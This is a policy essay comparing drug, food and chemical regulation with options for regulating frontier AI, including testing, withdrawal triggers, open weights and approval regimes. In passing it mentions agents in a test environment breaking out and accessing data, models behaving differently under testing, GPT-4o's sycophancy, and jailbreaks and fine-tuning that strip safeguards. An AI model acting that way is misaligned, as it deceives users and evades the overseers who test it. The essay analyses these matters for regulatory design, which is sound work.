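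In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers and sped up review. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the harm from drugs that the FDA later withdrew as unsafe at 56,000 life-years at most. On these figures, faster review did at least three times as much good as harm.

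The researchers converted economic gains into life-years instead of counting survivors. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* notes that they combined all kinds of drugs, so the balance of benefit and harm may differ for particular ones. Their estimate of the harm also covers only drugs whose dangers were discovered.

The delay before approval includes the time a company needs to run its tests and the time officials need to read the results. The fees shortened the time officials need, so their success is a good argument for hiring more reviewers but a poor one for dropping trials.

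Those trials are also the best reply to critics of approval, because they keep some harmful products away from people and produce knowledge that companies might not otherwise pay for. A drug company has to run trials before it can earn anything from a new drug. Trans fats faced no such requirement, and the trial that showed their effect on cholesterol came only in 1990. Trials can also show which patients benefit from a drug and at what dose, which makes the drug more valuable once doctors can prescribe it.

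### A simple model of the choice

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. A regulator must decide whether to let people use a product now or test it first:

- *p* is the chance that the product is harmful
- *b* is the yearly benefit of a sound product
- *h* is the yearly net harm of a harmful one
- *D* is the delay for testing, in years
- *s* is the share of harmful products that the test catches
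- *L* is the number of years from release to removal
- *K* is the harm that removal cannot undo

A harmful product that goes on sale does *hL* + *K* of harm in total. Testing prevents this only if the product is harmful and the test catches it. If the product is sound, people lose its benefit for *D* years. On average, testing first therefore pays if

*p* × *s* × (*hL* + *K*) > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *D*

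Suppose that *p* = 0.2, *b* = 10, *h* = 30, *D* = 1, *s* = 0.6 and *K* = 0. Benefits and harms could be in lives or millions of dollars, as long as both are in the same unit.

- benefit of testing: 0.2 × 0.6 × 30 × *L* = 3.6*L*
- cost of testing: 0.8 × 10 × 1 = 8
- testing pays if *L* is more than 8 ÷ 3.6, or about 2.2 years

Now suppose *K* = 70. This adds 0.2 × 0.6 × 70 = 8.4 to the benefit of testing, which is more than the cost of 8 even if the regulator removes the product immediately. Good surveillance can therefore substitute for testing when the harm ends with removal, but not when the harm persists, as with PFOA.

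When *K* is zero, the same numbers justify a delay of up to 45% of the time that removal would take. If a company can withdraw a faulty product in five days, roughly as OpenAI did with its flattering update, that is only about two days of testing. A lasting harm equal to only a tenth of a year's benefit (*K* = 1) would justify about five more days.

Slow removal of an additive doesn't by itself show that testing it first would have been worth the delay. Red No. 3 stayed in food for decades, but if it did people almost no harm each year, the total harm was still small.

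So far the test never rejects a sound product. Let *f* be the share of sound products that it wrongly fails, and *M* the number of years that people would have used them. The cost of testing becomes

(1 − *p*) × *b* × [*D* + *f* × (*M* − *D*)]

With *f* = 0.05 and *M* = 20, the loss from testing first rises from 8 to 15.6. If *K* is zero, testing first is then worthwhile only if removal would take more than 4.3 years. For a product with a long life, even a few false alarms can cause about as much loss as the delay.

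Delay matters more for a product with a short life. The essay on AI observes that models often last only 10 to 15 months, so a year of testing could use up most of a model's useful life. However, people would usually still have the previous model, so *b* should include only the new model's improvement over it.

The model also leaves out the cost of the tests and the products that companies never develop because testing is too expensive. It keeps the yearly benefit and harm constant, though both grow as a product gains users. It doesn't account for whether the people who benefit are the ones who suffer the harm, and it gives a death in 30 years the same weight as a death tomorrow. It assumes that *p* is known and that the choice is all or nothing, but a real regulator might disagree with the company about the risk, or allow a small release and learn from it.

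### Choices that nobody can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied how irreversibility affects a decision under uncertainty. Fisher restates their model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). The owner of a piece of land can develop it now or decide later. Development is permanent and its future value is uncertain, but the owner will learn that value before the later decision.

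Suppose development will later turn out to be worth either 60 or −40, with equal chances, while leaving the land alone is worth 0. An owner who must decide today would expect a gain of (60 − 40) ÷ 2 = 10 from developing, and so would develop. An owner who can wait to learn the value will develop only if it is 60, and so expects 60 ÷ 2 = 30. The difference of 20 is the option value of waiting. Developing now is better only if it earns more than 20 in the meantime.

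The option value is never negative, because someone with more information can always make the choice they would have made without it. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a regulator who cares only about average results can have good reason to delay a product that looks beneficial on average if some of its harm would be permanent.

The weakest assumption is that we will learn more just by waiting. The OECD stresses that waiting has this extra value only if there is an opportunity to learn more. If a government pauses a technology for a year and nobody studies it, people lose a year of benefits and learn nothing.

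### Liability, withdrawal and approval

A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to be careful even if no regulator checks its product. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better:

- whether companies or regulators know more about the risk
- whether companies could pay for all the harm they might do
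- whether they would face a lawsuit for it
- how much each system costs to run

Liability works well when companies know more than regulators, can afford the damages and expect victims to sue. Trans fats don't meet the last condition, because a heart patient can't tell whether they caused the disease. Shavell's 1983 working paper concludes that activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment need direct restrictions. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), finds that combining liability with regulation is generally best, because regulators lack information and some companies escape paying damages.

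Shavell's model assumes that a company knows its own risk, and this assumption is the model's weakest point when applied to new products. The company may not know the risk, and may prefer not to find out. Figueroa and his colleagues model this problem with a company that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, and a regulator that can act only once the product is on sale. If a product stays legal while its harms are unknown, a company that discovers a harm gets no benefit and has to pay a fine.

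A regulator that can ban a product without proof of harm may give the company a reason to investigate, since the findings could prevent an unnecessary ban. This works only if the company would still make some profit after paying the fine for a known harm. Figueroa and colleagues therefore find that a regulator may have to accept some inefficient decisions to get companies to investigate. The main limitation of their model is its assumption that companies cannot easily modify the product. This assumption fits PFOA better than a chatbot, which its developer can retrain.

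Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, combine approval, withdrawal and liability in one model:

1. A company pays for tests, and each result makes everyone more or less confident that the product is good.
2. The company gives up if confidence falls too far, and can start selling if it reaches the approval standard.
3. Evidence keeps arriving after release, and the regulator withdraws the product if confidence drops below a lower standard.

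Without regulation, the company would release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same from good and bad products. The best policy depends on how much a good product benefits people beyond the company's profit. When that extra benefit is small, Henry and colleagues recommend the approval and withdrawal standards that society would choose if it ran the tests itself. They add liability to discourage the company from spending too much on tests of a doubtful product. When the extra benefit is large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, they recommend more lenient standards and no liability. Otherwise the company might abandon a valuable product, because it pays for all the tests but gets only part of the benefit.

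This is a good argument against making approval as strict as possible. But in the model, the harm ends when the product leaves the market, and everyone sees the test results. Neither assumption held for PFOA, because the chemical persists and DuPont withheld data. Lenient approval is much riskier in such a case.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, consider activities that are costly to undo, such as company mergers. Information about their effects arrives only after they begin. The paper works out when a regulator should promise not to reconsider its approval. If reversing an approval would be very expensive, reviewing it later is less useful and the first decision matters more.

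### How quickly should people adopt AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the argument about irreversible choices to a technology that could speed up growth across the economy but might also cause a disaster, after which some industries would be unable to stop using it. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best policy is to introduce the technology first in the industries where the potential damage is smallest and expand gradually.

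In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If it is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After *t* quiet years, the remaining chance is

0.2 × e^(−0.05*t*) ÷ [0.2 × e^(−0.05*t*) + 0.8]

That comes to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. They also assume that half the industries using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if the gain is 1.8 points.

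A more productive technology should spread more slowly if it could do a lot of damage. The potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, and faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. When the potential damage is small, a more productive technology should spread faster.

The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, since nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs. A more basic weakness is that people in the model learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use in a few industries might teach people more.

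Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm becomes visible only through use. In his two-period model, the chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted. This is a reason to adopt the technology faster if people can stop using it.

To see why, suppose as before that a sound product is worth 10 a year, a harmful one does 30 of net harm, and the chance of harm is 40%. Full use for one year has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. After that year, people know whether the product is harmful and stop using it if it is, so the second year is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the two years break even. If people couldn't learn from the first year, release would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below 25%.

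Gans compares this with learning in a laboratory. In the table, an optimistic regulator is one who, before seeing any evidence, expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How people learn about harm | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through real use | Adopt faster | Slow down if optimistic; speed up if pessimistic |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slow down if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

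The model's weakest assumption is that full use is certain to reveal any harm within one period. With trans fats, near-universal use made the harm harder to see. More users produce more data, but researchers also need similar people who aren't using the product for comparison. Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, which answers this objection better than his model does.

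### Limited trials and speed limits

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyze such experiments in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a developer is more optimistic about the risks of its AI system than the rest of society is. Fines for actual harm then work poorly, because the developer doesn't expect to pay them and because they can't exceed what it can afford. A tax based on expected harm would have to correct for the developer's optimism, which the regulator can't observe and the developer has a reason to hide.

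The proposed solution has two stages. If the possible harm looks small enough, the regulator allows full release at once. If not, it restricts the system to a trial with a limited number of users, studies the results, and then approves or withdraws the system. The best size for the trial depends on how much information each additional user provides and how much harm the trial may do.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, as an example of such a trial. But in their model all users are alike, so any group of them would be a fair sample. The organizations in Project Glasswing were not a fair sample of users, and choosing the right people for a trial is much harder in practice than in the model.

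The model evaluates every outcome using the regulator's beliefs, which is an even greater weakness. If the developer is right and the regulator is too fearful, a compulsory trial only delays a good product, which is what critics of the FDA complain about. The model also has no trial option for irreversible releases, only a single decision to allow or forbid them, even though a small trial may be most valuable when a full release would be permanent.

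In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. They also assume that developers can't reverse its spread, and that a company may know more than the regulator but care less about harm. The best policy in their model is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A company that learns of a danger can still expand more slowly than the cap allows.

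The main attraction of the speed limit is that the regulator doesn't need to know exactly what the company knows or wants. It gives the best guaranteed result across all the possibilities in the model. REACH also ties its demands to scale, but a company can generally keep selling more of a chemical while it does the tests, whereas under a speed limit it would have to wait before selling more.

Choosing the cap is the hard part, because the regulator has to work it out from its own information about benefits and dangers, which may be poor. The proof shows that some cap is best, but a government can't use it to decide whether a new model should start with 10,000 users or 10 million.

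## Which lessons carry over to AI and which do not

The table compares the nine cases. Deciding what counts as the first signal takes some judgment, so the times are approximate.

| Case | What tests missed | Who held the evidence | First signal to action | Response | Did withdrawal end the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red No. 3 | Early studies missed tumors in male rats | Manufacturers and the FDA | 7 years (cosmetics), 42 (food) | Bans | There was probably little harm to end |
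| Food dyes and behavior | Animal studies did not measure behavior | Outside researchers | Over 30 years (EU), about 50 (US) | EU label, US pledges | Probably, for children who stopped eating them |
| Trans fats | Nobody had to run a cholesterol trial | Outside researchers | 13 years (US label), 25 (FDA order) | Labels, local bans, loss of GRAS status | Mostly |
| Asbestos | No tests came before use; doctors found the harm in workers | Doctors, then governments | 65 years (failed US ban), 100 (current one) | Bans | No: cancers appear decades later |
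| PFOA | No tests came before use | 3M and DuPont | 54 years (phase-out), 63 (US water limit) | Phase-out, lawsuits, water limits | No: it persists |
| Old chemicals under REACH | Many low-volume chemicals needed no new toxicity tests | Companies | 3.5 to 11 years from the law to registration | Deadlines for data | Only if the chemical breaks down |
| GPT-4o update | Sycophancy | OpenAI and users | Days | Withdrawal | Mostly, but not the results of bad advice |
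| Claude Mythos Preview | How criminals would use it | Anthropic, then outside testers | None: Anthropic acted before general release | Restricted release | Anthropic did not withdraw it |
| July 2026 break-in | The test itself did the harm | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 55 days until OpenAI told the victim | Containment, disclosure, a lawsuit | The attack ended, but agents had already accessed data |

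Missing evidence explains only some of the delays. US officials knew about the rat tumors and the dangers of asbestos for decades, so more testing would not have helped unless someone had been required to act on the results. The cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude any harmful products that testing kept off the market.

### Let testing rise with exposure

REACH requires more data as a company sells more of a chemical. One reason to do the same for AI is that evidence good enough for a small release may be far too weak for a large one. If 30,000 people use a new chatbot without one serious case, then by the rule of three the true rate is probably no higher than 1 in 10,000. That still allows up to 100 cases among a million users and 80,000 among 800 million.

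But the number of users is a poor guide to some of the worst dangers. One criminal with a model that can break into networks could do more damage than a million people asking for recipes, and the agents in the July break-in had no customers. Regulators would do better to base tests for hacking and weapons on what the model can do, however few people use it, and tests for emotional dependence on how many people use it and for how long. Developers should also be required to have the test results before they add users. REACH often doesn't require the equivalent from chemical companies.

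### Give old products a date for review

REACH's firm deadlines for old chemicals worked better than the FDA's open-ended treatment of Red No. 3.

Regulators could set review dates for an AI service rather than for each model, because the service outlasts its models. If developers replace them within months, a review after two years would mostly concern retired models. People have used ChatGPT since 2022 while OpenAI has changed the models behind it, and someone who grows dependent on a chatbot may do so over several versions. Regulators could also require a new review when a company gives an old model new tools, such as access to users' email, that the original tests did not cover.

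### Require companies to report adverse data

The PFOA case is the best argument for this duty, but self-reporting is a weak point even in strict systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's review of medical devices that use AI as stronger before sale than its monitoring afterwards, which relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports.

Also requiring specific tests would make it harder for companies to avoid reporting harm by not looking for it. *Trust but Verify* supports California's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and officials check their claims. The PFOA case suggests that this checking is essential.

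Minor reports could still overwhelm officials. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which adapts drug-safety monitoring to AI, proposes passing findings to regulators based on their severity rather than their number. That makes sense for a cyberattack, but each heart attack caused by trans fats looked like any other, so someone also needs to count the common cases.

### Fix in advance what triggers withdrawal

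A rule written months before the GPT-4o update, such as a week's delay for any unexplained concern from a tester, would have made it easier for OpenAI to stop the release. But people write such rules before they understand the harm. The Delaney Clause forced the FDA to ban a dye that probably hurt nobody, and an OpenAI list of concerns that trigger a delay might well have left out sycophancy.

Having no published triggers also causes problems. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department directed it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that another company had apparently told officials about a loophole in the models' safeguards. The government's own testing process could not yet have started. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains that companies have withheld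 models and re-released them without anyone knowing what made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

A trigger should therefore start a pause and a review with a deadline, and leave the final decision to that review. False alarms do less harm with a chatbot than with a food ingredient, because users can often return to the previous version within a day.

### Give outsiders access to usage data

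The C8 Science Panel could link PFOA to disease because outsiders had blood tests and medical histories from tens of thousands of people. Chat logs could be equally valuable for research on AI, but they contain confessions, medical details and business secrets, so a leak could hurt the people the research is meant to protect.

Companies may also delete the logs too soon. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default for businesses that build on its models, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's standard period is 90 days. A researcher studying a harm that develops over six months would find much of the logs gone.

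A panel of volunteers who agree to long-term storage of their data would address both problems. A panel as large as the C8 Health Project's 69,030 people would be less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Volunteers may differ from other users, but researchers could follow them across several models. *The Watchtower Imperative* also recommends separate baselines for different age groups, because longer sessions might be healthy for adults but a sign of dependence in adolescents.

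### Judge close substitutes together

DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, which also persists in water. An AI developer could likewise replace a criticized model with a similar one that has no recorded problems yet.

AI models that look alike can carry very different risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ too much to assess as one group. The GPT-4o update behaved quite differently from the earlier version of the same model. If regulators assumed that similar models carried similar risks, a developer could use an old model's good results to avoid testing a new one, as companies sometimes do with similar chemicals under REACH.

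The fairest rule is to count a serious finding about one model against closely related models until their developers test them, but not to count a clean result in their favor.

### A product that keeps changing

The FDA approves a particular molecule, which stays the same after approval, but a developer can change an AI model after testing by retraining it, rewriting its instructions or connecting it to new tools. Customers can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on even harmless examples can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

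Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a single certificate goes out of date quickly. The remedy is to repeat the tests after each important change to the AI system. That would be impractical for a two-year rat study, but a computer can rerun many AI evaluations in hours. Repeating the tests won't reveal harms that no existing test measures.

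The speed of AI releases makes those harms harder to study. An update can reach hundreds of millions of people in two days, and another may replace it before researchers finish a long trial. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) both warn that frontier models may also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use.

### Deliberate misuse and the missing dose

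Hardly anyone looks for ways to make a food dye more dangerous, but some people look for ways to make an AI model more dangerous. Suppose one wording gets past a model's safeguards and turns up in one of every million ordinary conversations. A test of 1,000 random conversations would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others. The rule of three is of little use for estimating the risk from attackers, so testers have to search for weaknesses as an attacker would.

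AI also has no agreed counterpart to dose, so regulators can't set anything like an acceptable daily intake. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale for AI like the hazard categories of nuclear facilities, with required safeguards for each level. US agencies would publish the scale within six months. It would help regulators compare models, but because it mainly measures hazard, they could not use it to determine how much use is safe.

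For some harms, researchers could try rough substitutes for dose, such as hours of conversation a week for emotional dependence, and the number of attempts or the amount of computing power for hacking. Testers could then go beyond normal use, as toxicologists do when they give rats much higher doses than people get. They would have the same difficulty working out what the results mean at ordinary levels.

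### Open weights cannot be recalled

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, but it can't recall gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and note that people download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. Anyone with a copy can switch off external filters, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

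As with PFOA, this strengthens the case for testing before release, and the tests also have to be harsher. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing the worst case means testing how much harm a model could do after someone deliberately retrains it.

Developers have some ways to make this retraining harder. The Singapore document cites a study in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models protected after the main training. But Casper and colleagues report that another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering may also work poorly against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

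Open weights benefit outside researchers, who can study the models closely, and people with little money, who can adapt them. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, though it warns against treating this as proof of safety. The record is mildly reassuring about past models but is much weaker evidence about more capable ones.

A developer could reduce the risk of publishing a model's weights by offering the model as a hosted service first. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to 12 months. Governments can use that gap to learn from hosted models before open ones match them. But according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), they lack a clear procedure for deciding when to restrict an open release. A national rule would also have little effect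 on weights that a developer publishes in another country.

### Hosted models are easier to control

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, regulators have advantages that no food or chemicals agency ever had. *Beyond Training* looks at services from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All four can already identify business customers, log their requests, and limit or revoke their access. The government's order on Fable 5 relied on this kind of control, which can cut off every customer at once or only certain ones. The FDA has no similar way to stop people from using an additive they have already bought.

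Outsiders still have to trust much of what the companies report. None of the services signs its evaluation results in a way that lets others verify them, so independent testers need to run at least some of the tests themselves.

### What approval presupposes

People often suggest "an FDA for AI" without saying which parts of the FDA they mean. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system with two linked parts. The regulator makes a company run tests before it can go further, and uses the results to decide whether it may. They then ask what has to be true for this to work:

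| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule or device | Updates, tools and fine-tuning blur what counts as new |
| Companies that officials can identify | Drug makers register their products before human trials | Developers are well known, but many other businesses adapt their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Doctors know many likely harms, such as liver damage | Some harms have no known probability, and others may be unimagined |
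| Tests and development that officials can see | Hospitals, funders and regulators all see parts of the work | Much of it happens inside companies, though large training runs need visible amounts of computing power |

They think the greatest obstacle may be the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Testers tend to check the scenarios they can imagine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, financial stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

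Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. In 1906 the US government got the power to inspect drugs already on sale and remove them, but it didn't start reviewing new drugs before sale until the 1930s. AI regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the weakness of this plan, which is that a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

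Their paper also includes an argument for approval that critics rarely address. A drug company behaves well partly because it will need the regulator to approve its next product. AI developers release new models often, so this incentive could be even stronger for them.

### Approval as a source of information

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives more weight to what society learns from the approval process. Drug companies have to produce evidence, and the FDA makes much of it public. AI Now wants developers to provide evidence of their systems' benefits as well, because weighing benefits against harms requires evidence of both. The report takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

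AI Now finds that the FDA has much less power once a drug is on sale. According to figures cited by Carpenter and Ezell, companies promised 85 further studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments. A regulator that accepts promises of later research on AI should expect similar trouble unless permission to operate lapses when the results are late.

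According to AI Now, approval fits particular applications better than the general models they are built on. Testers can check whether a tool reads X-rays correctly, but they can't list every harm a general model might cause. Still, approving only applications would leave a large gap. Many people confide in ChatGPT, a general chatbot, about their mental health, and the July break-in involved no application that a regulator could have approved.

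The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Stein and Dunlop, applies lessons from the FDA to general models themselves. Carpenter and Ezell list it among proposals for FDA-style licensing and cite it for the idea that officials may need to approve what deployers do, because a business that adds its own safeguards or monitoring can change a model's risk. The report's case for stricter rules from the start is strongest for catastrophic risks, where waiting to learn from mistakes could do too much harm. Reviewing every deployer would be a huge task, so officials would have to limit reviews to risky uses.

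### Replies and newer proposals

Critics doubt that approval would make people safer. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* points out that developers can't predict all their own models' failures, so a government certificate would give "at most a false sense of security". It also repeats the concern that compliance costs would favor large companies over startups. A certificate would mislead people less if it described what testers had tried and found, without declaring the model safe.

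Requiring approval before release also faces a constitutional objection. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that making a company get permission to release a tool that generates speech may be an illegal prior restraint, meaning censorship in advance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that an approval process could include enough legal safeguards for developers even if the First Amendment protects these models. Courts would probably have to settle this, but a review limited to hacking and weapons would be easier to defend than one that judged the opinions in a model's output.

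Support for approval continues too. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wants an approval process like the FDA's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing one in steps, and starting before training instead of before release:

1. Developers notify the government about planned training runs for frontier models.
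2. As the risks grow, they must also submit a risk assessment, with details of their security and their plans for testing.
3. Eventually, some training runs need approval.

Others prefer something between a government agency and self-regulation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modeled on FINRA, which the US brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of US deployment. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test models. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also favors independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls.

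Nguyen and colleagues think a body like FINRA could work, but they compare industry funding to the way bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies before 2008. They want neutral funding for writing the safety standards and company funding for shared testing equipment. They also want testers to have guaranteed access to models, because a tester who needs a company's permission can examine only what the company chooses to show. Carpenter has turned to insurance, and his AI Frontiers profile mentions mathematical models of how insurers might use war games to underwrite catastrophic AI risks.

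### Objections that recent events have changed

In July 2024 AI Now called any form of enforcement before release "a distant prospect". That objection is much weaker now that the US government reviews some models before release and members of Congress have proposed giving it the power to block their release.

In 2026, testers could clearly show that new models were better at breaking into networks, which also weakened the claim that tests can't measure AI risks, at least for hacking. Testers have made far less progress in measuring loneliness, dependence and other slow harms, so a model could pass a strict review and still hurt many people.

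The July break-in strengthens the objection that a review at release comes too late. A review before training, as the 2025 proposal recommends, might have exposed the weak isolation of OpenAI's test environment, but only if officials had examined the testing plans closely rather than simply approving the training run.

The government's handling of Fable 5 strengthens the complaint that approval can be arbitrary. It is a good argument for published criteria and a right of appeal, but a weaker one against requiring approval, because officials intervened without any approval law.

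Whether testing delays a release too long depends on the harm being tested for. If a model lasts 10 to 15 months, a 30-day review takes up 7% to 10% of that time, which may be justified to check whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. A six-month study of emotional dependence would take up 40% to 60%. Developers could run that study during a staged release, while most people keep using the previous model.
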